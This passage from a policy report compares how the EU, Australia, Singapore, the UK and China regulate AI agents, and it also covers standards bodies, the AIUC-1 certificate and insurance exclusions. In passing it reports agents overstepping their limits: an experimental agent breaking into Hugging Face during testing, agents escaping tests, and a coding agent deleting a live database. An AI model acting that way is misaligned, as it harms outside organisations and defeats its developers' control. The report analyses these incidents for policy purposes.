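The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

The delay happened mainly because the standards weren't ready. More than 1,000 experts contribute to them, and in April the draft on risk management alone had over 400 requests for reconsideration. Only the draft on quality management had finished its public consultation. CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the set by the end of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed standards directly after a successful vote on the draft. The Commission would still need to cite them.

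It would have been harsh to punish companies for not meeting unfinished specifications. But the delay lets more systems avoid the duties, because most high-risk systems sold before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make its agent safer.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. In that case, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", or companies could try to comply with the general wording of the Act. Complying with the general wording would probably be much harder for a small software company than for a large developer that has lawyers to interpret it.

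### Rules for the model underneath

The EU already regulates the developers of the models that agents use. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". EU law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

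A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of these models must always assess four risks, including loss of control and cyber attack. They must also test a model with the tools it would have as an agent, and hold back its release if the risk is unacceptable, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

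In practice the EU, like Congress, is dealing with the largest developers first. The AI Act has little bearing on, for example, which mailboxes a hospital's AI purchasing agent can open.

### Products, essential services and banks

Three other EU laws fill some of this gap because they regulate networks and software whether or not AI is involved.

NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, covers essential and important services, including most hospitals with 50 or more staff. These organisations must control access, check their suppliers' security and plan for disruption, and their senior managers must approve the measures. The rules don't mention AI agents, but they would make it hard for a hospital to justify giving an AI purchasing agent every password.

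NIS2 also has a useful definition of an incident, which covers any event that compromises data or services, with or without an attacker. A hospital would therefore have to report an agent that accidentally wiped an important database, a case the American reporting law might miss. The main weakness of NIS2 is that it is applied unevenly, because it relies on national laws. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, 19 of the 27 member states still hadn't fully adopted theirs.

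The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, their products must be secure by default, resist unauthorised access and receive security updates. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty might apply when a forged email reliably fools a purchasing agent, but nobody has settled whether prompt injection counts as a product flaw. The law also leaves out many services that run entirely in the cloud, as a lot of agents do.

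Nannini and colleagues point out a larger gap. They find no EU law that requires an agent, in advance, to avoid causing harm in normal operation if it isn't high-risk and isn't part of a physical product. For example, an agent that keeps ordering the wrong size of glove could comply with all these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security, but it can't require an agent to avoid this kind of harm.

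Banks and insurers have stricter rules under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which has applied since January 2025. They must test their systems, keep a register of technology suppliers, and write audit and exit rights into important contracts. A company that sells an agent to a bank will probably have to accept these terms. European supervisors can also oversee "critical" suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

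One mistake by an agent can lead to several reports:

| Law | Who reports | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The hospital, utility or other covered service | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident |
| DORA | The financial firm | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software's maker | 24 hours after learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident |
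| GDPR, the data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after learning of a breach |
| AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | The provider of a high-risk system | Usually 15 days |

If a bank's agent emailed thousands of customers' records to the wrong company, the bank might have to report under both DORA and the GDPR. The Commission has proposed a single place to file such reports. This would save work during an emergency and help authorities notice when the same agent had failed at several organisations.

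The GDPR applies to most business agents because they handle personal data. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents. It confirmed that the organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains legally responsible for the agent's data processing, even if the agent chose the steps itself.

### Australia's plans after the Medicare incident

Australia has moved quickly since September, but most of what it has announced isn't law. PM&C, the prime minister's department, found OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare incident inadequate and made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in full on 10 November. Some are only recommendations to consider an idea, so accepting them doesn't commit the government to a new rule.

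| Status | Measure | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Report serious cyber incidents, within 12 hours for the worst | Operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals with intensive care units |
| Promised | A regulator with "significant penalties", and duties on security, testing and incident reporting | Developers of the most advanced models |
| To be considered | Criminal penalties for extreme breaches, and an offence of failing to prevent harm | Developers |
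| Guidance | Name an executive accountable for AI risks | Government, critical infrastructure and large companies |

The review asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, but the prime minister has promised to require it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

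Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties under consideration for developers. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

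The first duty is the most relevant to the summer's incidents, because it would apply while a developer was still training a model. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the independent testing, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry wanted to go further and place independent experts inside the leading companies. Its plan resembles the American SAFE AI proposal, but Australia would find it hard to impose on laboratories in California.

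The possible "failure to prevent" offence would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the harm, which suits cases where an agent acts without instructions. Australia and the UK already have similar offences for bribery. A court would need some way to judge which steps were reasonable, so voluntary documents such as the ten American practices could become important evidence.

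The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that those in charge should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. His point about fines is plausible for small ones, but the threat of prison could also make managers slower to admit an incident. The review's fourth recommendation, legal protection for companies that report incidents, addresses this. Australia already limits how officials can use information that organisations volunteer about cyber attacks. The recommended protection would need to exclude companies that hid a problem until someone else found it.

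These plans change little for deployers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that large organisations appoint an executive accountable for their own use of AI as well as for attacks. If an Australian hospital gave its agent too much access, that executive would be the obvious person to ask, but the guidance does not compel the hospital to appoint one.

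### Singapore, the UK and China

Singapore has written the most direct guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a four-part framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations should limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before they use it, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and tell users what it can do. The authority asks organisations to choose the points where a person must approve an action, and warns that people may trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

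The framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Singapore's financial regulator could give similar advice more weight. In November 2025 it proposed AI risk guidelines that cover agents and apply to all financial institutions. Breaching guidelines isn't an offence in Singapore, but the regulator can take a breach into account when it judges how well a bank manages risk.

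The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on general cyber security law. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to manage risks to their networks or face fines of up to £17 million. They cover NHS trusts in England, so they would probably apply to the hospital in the glove example. The National Cyber Security Centre provides technical advice, and sector regulators enforce the rules. The government published a voluntary code of practice on the security of AI systems in January 2025.

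The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the 2018 regulations to around 1,000 companies that manage other organisations' IT. These companies would have to give a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. This could help regulate AI agents, because a company that runs an agent inside a hospital's network might count as managing the hospital's IT.

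China regulates AI services for the public more tightly than AI used inside organisations. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to prevent illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The rules exempt organisations that don't offer the service to the public, so they wouldn't cover an AI purchasing agent used only inside a company. The EU's high-risk duties don't cover such an agent either.

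Chinese cyber security law still applies to the network. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour, and most other operators within four. In March 2026, the authorities reportedly told state bodies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install the popular open-source agent OpenClaw on office computers. A ban like this is quick and easy to check, but it also stops safe uses.

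| | Security duties for important networks | Duties for developers of advanced models | Measures specific to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Law | Law | Guidance, with some standards in draft |
| UK | Law | Mostly voluntary | Guidance |
| Australia | Law | Promised for 2027 | Guidance |
| Singapore | Law | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary framework |
| China | Law | Law, mainly for public services | Reported restrictions on state bodies |

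The laws in the first column are the most practical starting point for deployers because regulators can enforce them with penalties. Any of these governments could tell hospitals that "access control" includes an agent's passwords without passing a new AI law.

### When an agent acts in another country

Existing law works reasonably well when a foreign company sells an agent. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when only the system's results are used in the EU. If a German hospital sent job applications to an American recruiter whose agent ranked them, running the agent on computers in Ohio would not exempt the recruiter from the Act.

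Foreign providers of high-risk systems also need a representative in the EU, so that authorities have someone to contact. Nannini and colleagues believed in April that most American agent companies hadn't addressed this requirement. The EU can enforce its rules against a company with no European office by keeping its product off the market, and few large developers would want to lose their European customers.

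The law works much less well when an agent breaks into a foreign network during a test. Suppose an experimental agent in California gets into a hospital's network in Lyon. The developer hasn't sold the agent in Europe, and the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on sale. The Act's duties for general-purpose models might help, since they include managing risks during development, but it's unclear whether they would cover a model that the developer never releases in the EU. The hospital would probably have to report the break-in under NIS2, but the developer, which knows far more about what happened, might not have to tell anyone in France.

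Criminal law doesn't fit either. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, prosecutors must show that a person knew the access was unauthorised. If the developer's staff sincerely believed that the test was isolated, they didn't know the access was unauthorised. Australia's home affairs minister wants to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence could do that, but Australia would still need to obtain evidence and defendants from another country.

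Australia's planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies "operating in Australia", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would probably cover OpenAI, which has customers there, but might not cover a laboratory with no Australian business, even if its agent did more damage. To fix this, the bill could also cover any developer whose agent gains access to an Australian system.

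PM&C recommends encouraging developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. The parliamentary inquiry suggested letting companies train models in Australia only if security agencies got early access. But a country that wants the investment may be reluctant to enforce strict rules, and a developer can train its models elsewhere.

The developer's home country has the most direct power, because it can inspect the laboratory before an agent escapes. For most of the incidents in 2026, that country was the United States. The American agencies already advise laboratories to work with the organisations their agents affect. If Congress required this, including for victims abroad, the hospital in Lyon would hear from the developer directly and could change its passwords the same day.

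## Can standards organisations, industry groups and insurers do it without legislation?

Private bodies can write good standards for agents, and large customers and insurers can push many deployers to follow them. But this does little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. The best-known commercial certificate for agents tests many of the right things, although the company that issues it also wrote the standard and sells insurance to firms that pass.

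### Who writes the standards

| Body | Who takes part | Usual pace | Main work relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | About three years | How to manage AI (ISO/IEC 42001) |
| IETF, which writes internet protocols | Anyone, though mostly engineers from technology companies | Often several years | Drafts on agents' identity and permissions |
| ETSI, a European telecoms standards body | Companies, governments and researchers that pay to join | About a year for its AI security standard | Basic security for AI systems |
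| OWASP, a software security non-profit | Volunteer specialists | About a year for its list | The ten main security risks of agents |
| Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects | Programmers and the companies that fund it | Months | Protocols that connect agents |

Countries vote on ISO and IEC standards, which gives the standards wide authority but slows their development. Their joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, dates from 2017, and the American standards institute ANSI serves as its secretariat, according to ISO. In October 2024, the committee extended the deadline for a standard that classifies AI systems by nine months, to April 2027, over a British objection (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Indiplomacy (2026) reports that in April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI. At the usual pace, it would appear in about 2029.

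The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review whether its precautions work. It doesn't bar a purchasing agent from editing bank details. A hospital could give its agent that access and still be certified if it had assessed the risk properly and recorded its reasons.

ETSI moved faster because it started from an existing text, the British government's voluntary code of January 2025. Under one provision of its standard, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. OWASP's list of risks, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. The list is advice rather than a standard, so there is nothing to comply with, but other bodies use it as a checklist.

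The Linux Foundation hosts the two most important agent protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools, and A2A lets agents from different companies exchange messages. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, funded by all three companies and others, to look after MCP.

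### Connecting agents and restraining them

MCP spread quickly without a law because a company that ignored it would have had to build a separate connection for every tool. If the hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent used different formats, both organisations would lose business, so both have a reason to adopt a common protocol without the threat of punishment.

A safety standard is different because part of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose better controls on its agents would cost the hospital £20,000 a year, but would save it £15,000 in expected losses and save its patients and suppliers £30,000. Adopting them would leave the hospital £5,000 worse off, even though everyone together would be £25,000 better off. The hospital would probably adopt them if it had to compensate patients and suppliers for their losses, or if an important customer insisted.

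The protocol bodies have mostly worked on connecting agents. In July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to consider a new IETF group on agent communication. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), participants agreed by 155 to 30 in a show of hands that the need for interoperability was clear, and favoured forming the group by 154 to 51. But the proposed charter excluded the "behavioral security" of agents. One participant objected and wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse.

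Participants voted 124 to 38 against the proposed scope, though they had many other complaints, including that nobody had defined "agent". There may also be more interest in developing the protocols than in using them, since 137 people offered to write or review drafts and only 42 offered to implement the protocols.

Leaving behaviour out makes sense because a protocol can deliver an order for 400 cartons accurately but can't detect that the hospital wanted 40. MCP has the same limit. Its 2025 specification said that a person should always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but acknowledged that the protocol couldn't enforce this.

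Standards for connecting agents overlap with safety standards mainly on identity. A supplier's computer needs to check the credentials of the hospital's agent before accepting an order, and the hospital can use the same credentials to restrict the agent or cut it off. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. The March version listed authors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and three security companies, and an IETF working group has since adopted the draft. Companies could start following much of it before the IETF finishes, because they already have the underlying technology.

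*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that link what a user intended, what the agent had authority to do, and what it did. Such records would make the hospital agent's split order easier to spot. However, the proposal comes from two individuals, and the May version was due to expire in November.

The division of work could also leave gaps. One IETF group handles agents' identity, another handles authorisation, and the Linux Foundation controls MCP and A2A. The organisers of the Vienna meeting said in their IETF slides that they could coordinate with the others but "cannot direct" them. A participant asked whether anyone would specify a lasting owner for each agent, because credentials expire and an investigator may need to know months later who was responsible.

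### Three ways to compel without a law

**A dominant network can impose a standard by contract.** Card companies were able to do this with PCI DSS because a shop that refused the terms couldn't take cards. They could do the same for agents that pay by card. Cloud and email companies also have this power. If a hospital's email provider blocked every agent that used an employee's password, the hospital would probably give its agent a separate account within days.

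But a network's operator will mostly protect its own interests. An email provider that also sells agents would hesitate to impose a rule that made them less useful. The Agentic AI Foundation couldn't impose a rule through MCP, because MCP is an open protocol that anyone can use without signing a contract.

**Customers can demand a certificate.** A large bank can refuse to buy an agent from a software company that doesn't have a certificate. This works best when the buyer is bigger than the seller. Customer pressure would do less to change how the hospital sets up its own agent, because patients are unlikely to ask about the purchasing department's passwords. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was buying the agents that OpenAI was testing.

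**Insurers can set conditions for cover.** During the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. But they acted after paying for heavy losses, and agents haven't yet caused many claims.

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that insurance will discipline companies faster than any government framework, because "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." This would be true if the law or a customer required cover, but at present a hospital whose insurer refuses to cover its AI purchasing agent can run the agent uninsured.

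### What the AIUC-1 certificate covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard contains more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor examines the certified company every year, and AIUC repeats technical tests of the company's agent every quarter. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs.

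Many of the controls are design rules that an inspector can check. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company should show that the agent can use only approved tools, that software limits the rate or value of its transactions, and that a log records each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval is a supplementary control in this example, which is reasonable if the limits are strict.

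The tests are large compared with most tests of agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of an agent product it developed, covering invented answers, prompt injection and other failures. Even if an agent passed 900 random tests, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 300, by the 3/n rule. Because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, the tests are better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

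A bigger weakness is that the company being certified has a lot of control over what the audit covers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A software supplier could get a certificate for a purchasing agent that only drafts orders, then sell the hospital a version that also sends them. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools and model versions were audited and to see the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

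Even a well-chosen scope can't cover everything the hospital does after the sale. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a deployed agent is properly controlled. Certifying the supplier's product can't establish that either. If the hospital gives the agent access to the payroll mailbox, neither the audit nor the quarterly tests will have examined that choice.

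### Who profits from the certificate?

| Who | What they earn | Reason to be strict | Reason to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Income from certification and insurance | Claims against certified agents cost it money | Easier certificates attract more customers |
| The auditor | Fees from the company it audits | It could lose its reputation or accreditation | The client can choose another auditor next year |
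| The certified company | Sales to cautious customers | Failures are expensive and embarrassing | It wants to pass quickly and cheaply |

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business creates an opposing incentive, because AIUC would lose money if it certified dangerous agents.

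This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If a start-up arranged a policy, kept 10% of the risk and passed the rest to larger insurers, a £1 million claim would cost it £100,000, which a few extra customers could make up for. The certification income also arrives immediately, while serious claims might take years. The incentive applies only to certified companies that buy the insurance.

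Several organisations that promote the certificate also have an interest in it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, helped develop AIUC-1, according to Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against it. In June, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's early investors, and AIUC may well assess agents that run on Anthropic's models. None of this shows that anyone has influenced a result. Disclosing such investments on the certificate would still be sensible, since auditors of company accounts have to avoid owning shares in their clients.

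AIUC also has a commercial interest in its advice to financial authorities, which recommends outside assessment for some high-risk agents. But AIUC says the authorities needn't prescribe any particular certificate, and much of the advice would be useful to a competitor.

### What insurers cover, and what they exclude

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may unintentionally cover an agent's mistakes. Insurers have started to remove this cover from general liability policies, which pay for injuries and damage to other people's property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

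Suppose the hospital's agent buys latex gloves by mistake, and a visitor has a severe allergic reaction. Under the broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay on the grounds that the injury arose out of generative AI. The hospital might reply that a nurse should have read the box. A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that no leading court case has interpreted the exclusions yet, so it's hard to predict who would win. The definition of generative AI is also very broad, covering any trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

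Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. An Australian report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. But in July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The American insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

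Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to agents. If a criminal uses an agent to steal the hospital's data, the policy will probably apply as it would to any other theft. But most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. The purchasing agent's split order involves no attacker and no stolen password, so the hospital might have no claim.

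People who comment on these exclusions often sell something related to them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers the evidence to price AI risks, says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Insurers can profit twice, by excluding a risk from an old policy and then charging extra to cover it in a new one.

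Exclusions can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for its own mistakes. But they also remove the insurer's reason to inspect the agent. If the company doesn't know it has lost cover, which Kenneally believes is common, its agent might go uninspected and the company might have no added reason to be careful.

### Setting a price with few claims

An insurer can only reward safety through premiums if it knows which agents are safer. Doyle described claims so far as very limited. Suppose an insurer covers 500 deployers for £1 million each and receives no claims in its first year. By the 3/n rule, the true claim rate could still be as high as 0.6% a year, so the expected cost of a policy could be between almost nothing and £6,000. The insurer couldn't tell from this record whether a deployer with better logs deserved a discount.

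The data also go out of date when developers release new models. Lawsuits add little useful data. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Carrier Management, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but many concerned copyright, patents and privacy rather than agents that deleted or bought the wrong thing.

Insurers could also face many claims at once if deployers share a model. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can rely on only a few happening each year. But if all 500 deployers use the same model and an update makes it pay forged invoices, they could all claim in the same week, for a total of up to £500 million. According to Claims Journal, some insurers are discussing exclusions for events like this, which would leave deployers without cover when the damage was most widespread.

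Insurers can partly avoid these problems by looking at what an agent can do. AIUC suggests recording the maximum value and speed of the agent's transactions, the sensitivity of the data it can read, and how many organisations rely on the same model. If the hospital's ordering system caps spending at £50,000 a week and staff review the orders every Friday, the insurer knows roughly the most that mistaken orders could cost before someone notices. It can then offer a lower premium for the cap without estimating how often the agent fails. The lower premium gives the hospital a financial reason to adopt the controls with the best evidence behind them.

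Monitoring could eventually supply better data. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would see near misses as well as claims. But like AIUC, it would be judging its own product when it set the premium.

### Who checks the auditors?

The usual answer to doubts about auditors is accreditation, in which another body checks that they are competent. BSI, the British standards organisation, describes a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001. According to DIGIT, it is meant to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. Few firms are accredited so far. The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard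 accreditation*).

AIUC-1 has had a weaker safeguard, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. In October it partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body, on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a common audit of software companies' controls. It could provide useful outside oversight, especially if it can remove a careless auditor without AIUC's agreement.

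However, accreditation doesn't change who pays the auditor. The best evidence on how that affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India, that were legally required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013, in which a random group of factories were assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, and an AI agent's safety is harder to measure than a factory's pollution.

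Public oversight can also uncover poor work. The United States created a regulator for company auditors in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. In 2024, its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits examined, down from 46% a year earlier. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. But these were experienced firms working under a strict law, and there is little reason to expect new firms auditing a new technology to do better. AI developers have no such regulator, so those that meet the White House's December deadline will choose their own auditors.

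Publishing test results would help buyers judge agents for themselves. American car insurers fund an institute that buys ordinary cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings. The manufacturer doesn't choose the car or pay for the test. Insurers could fund a similar laboratory for agents, which would buy a supplier's product as a hospital would and report what its testers got the product to do. The laboratory would have to withhold the details of an attack until the supplier had fixed the flaw.

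Large buyers could copy the Gujarat method without a law. A group of hospitals could require each software supplier to pay into a common fund, which would assign the auditors and have a second firm repeat one audit in ten. Suppliers would have to agree to this to sell to those hospitals, but one that sold only to small clinics could still choose its own auditor.

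## Should the standards be binding?

Customers and insurers can press an organisation to control its agents only if it needs the sales or the insurance. The law could bind everyone else, and the case for using it is good where an agent could harm people who never agreed to the risk. The case for detailed rules about how organisations manage their agents is weaker, because such rules are expensive to follow and often cover the wrong things.

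Most people in this debate want some rules and mainly disagree about which ones should be binding. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, who sees a broad consensus forming for mandatory testing. OpenAI supports some mandatory measures but is more cautious about letting the government block models. Nearly everyone is talking about developers, so some of the arguments apply less well to a hospital that uses AI agents.

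### Harm to outsiders

Giella reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wants strong governance "to prevent AI risks being externalized". A company externalises a risk when it benefits from an activity and someone else bears part of the danger. Hugging Face is the clearest case, because it wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test, didn't know about it, and couldn't have negotiated a contract about it beforehand.

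One argument against binding standards is that much of the harm so far has fallen on the organisations that used the agents, and they already have reason to protect their own data. This weakens the case for regulating agents that can damage only their deployer's files, but not the case for regulating agents that can reach other people's money, records or systems. Many agents are hard to classify this way, though. For example, the database SaaStr lost was its own, but the records in it described more than a thousand executives.

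### Competition and withdrawn promises

ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) reports Brad Smith's argument that AI companies can't regulate themselves effectively while they compete for customers. Suppose an extra month of containment checks would cost a developer $50 million if its rivals skipped them, but only $10 million if its rivals did them too. A developer that valued the added safety at $30 million would skip the checks if it had to act alone, but would be better off under a rule that required every developer to do them.

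OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some advanced models in recent months, citing safety, according to ABC News. But the Trump administration had also been pressing laboratories to delay releases, so it's hard to tell how voluntary the delays were. A delayed release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

A national rule also does not bind foreign competitors. Axios (2025) reported that in May 2025, Smith and three other technology executives pressed senators for minimal regulation so that the United States could stay ahead of China. This is a serious objection to slowing down American developers, but a weak one to a rule about which accounts a hospital's agent can use, because that rule would apply whether the model was American or Chinese.

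The other worry about self-regulation is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They acknowledged that developers had made progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that these commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

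The letter mentions no particular broken promise, but there are examples. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise. It was free to do so because no law had required the promise.

Microsoft's views on regulation have changed several times:

- **September 2023:** Smith told senators that the government should license AI products in sensitive areas. He compared this to the way the FAA certifies Boeing's aircraft, according to the Seattle radio station KUOW.
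- **May 2025:** He was among the executives who urged a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes.
- **February 2026:** He said AI companies could act responsibly without legislation, for example on child safety and the future of work, according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*.
- **October 2026:** He complained that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk, and called for emergency brakes and incident reports (Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*).
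- **December 2026:** He asked Congress to require safety testing of the most advanced models, because voluntary disclosure was not enough, as AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

The latest position is partly a return to the first. Changing one's mind is reasonable after a summer of break-ins, and the February remark wasn't about agents that escape from tests. But it would be unwise to rely on voluntary controls outlasting a company's current view of regulation.

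Governments can change their rules too. The EU postponed its requirements for listed high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, shortly before they were due to start. But legislators have to change a law in public, whereas a company can drop an internal practice without telling anyone.

### Too much and too little

The most detailed criticism of process rules comes from Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a Microsoft-funded project at Queen Mary University of London. They argue that the EU's AI Act covers too much because it requires the same processes for very different uses, so a requirement that suits credit scoring at a bank may be inappropriate for moderating posts on a social network. They also argue that it covers too little, because legislators couldn't list risks that nobody had anticipated in 2024, such as deepfakes. Coding agents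 that delete live databases would be another example.

They add that detailed process rules tend to become checklists, which improve safety only if the rules' drafters correctly predicted which steps would prevent harm.

This argument is convincing, but it only counts against one kind of binding rule. Another kind requires a result and leaves the method to the organisation. European data protection law mostly works this way, and Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority tried to avoid responsibility under it after its automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

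Rules about results also have problems. A regulator might punish the hospital for a fault in the model that only the developer knew about, because companies in the supply chain often keep such information confidential. Regulators also tend to publish guidance and treat organisations that follow it more leniently, which partly restores the checklist.

A limit on access, such as a ban on editing bank details, avoids many of these difficulties because an inspector can test it directly. Reed and colleagues think that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards isn't enough, and that organisations must use technical controls to restrict what it can do. Even this rule would need exceptions, such as one for an agent whose job is to update bank details.

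### Rules that go out of date

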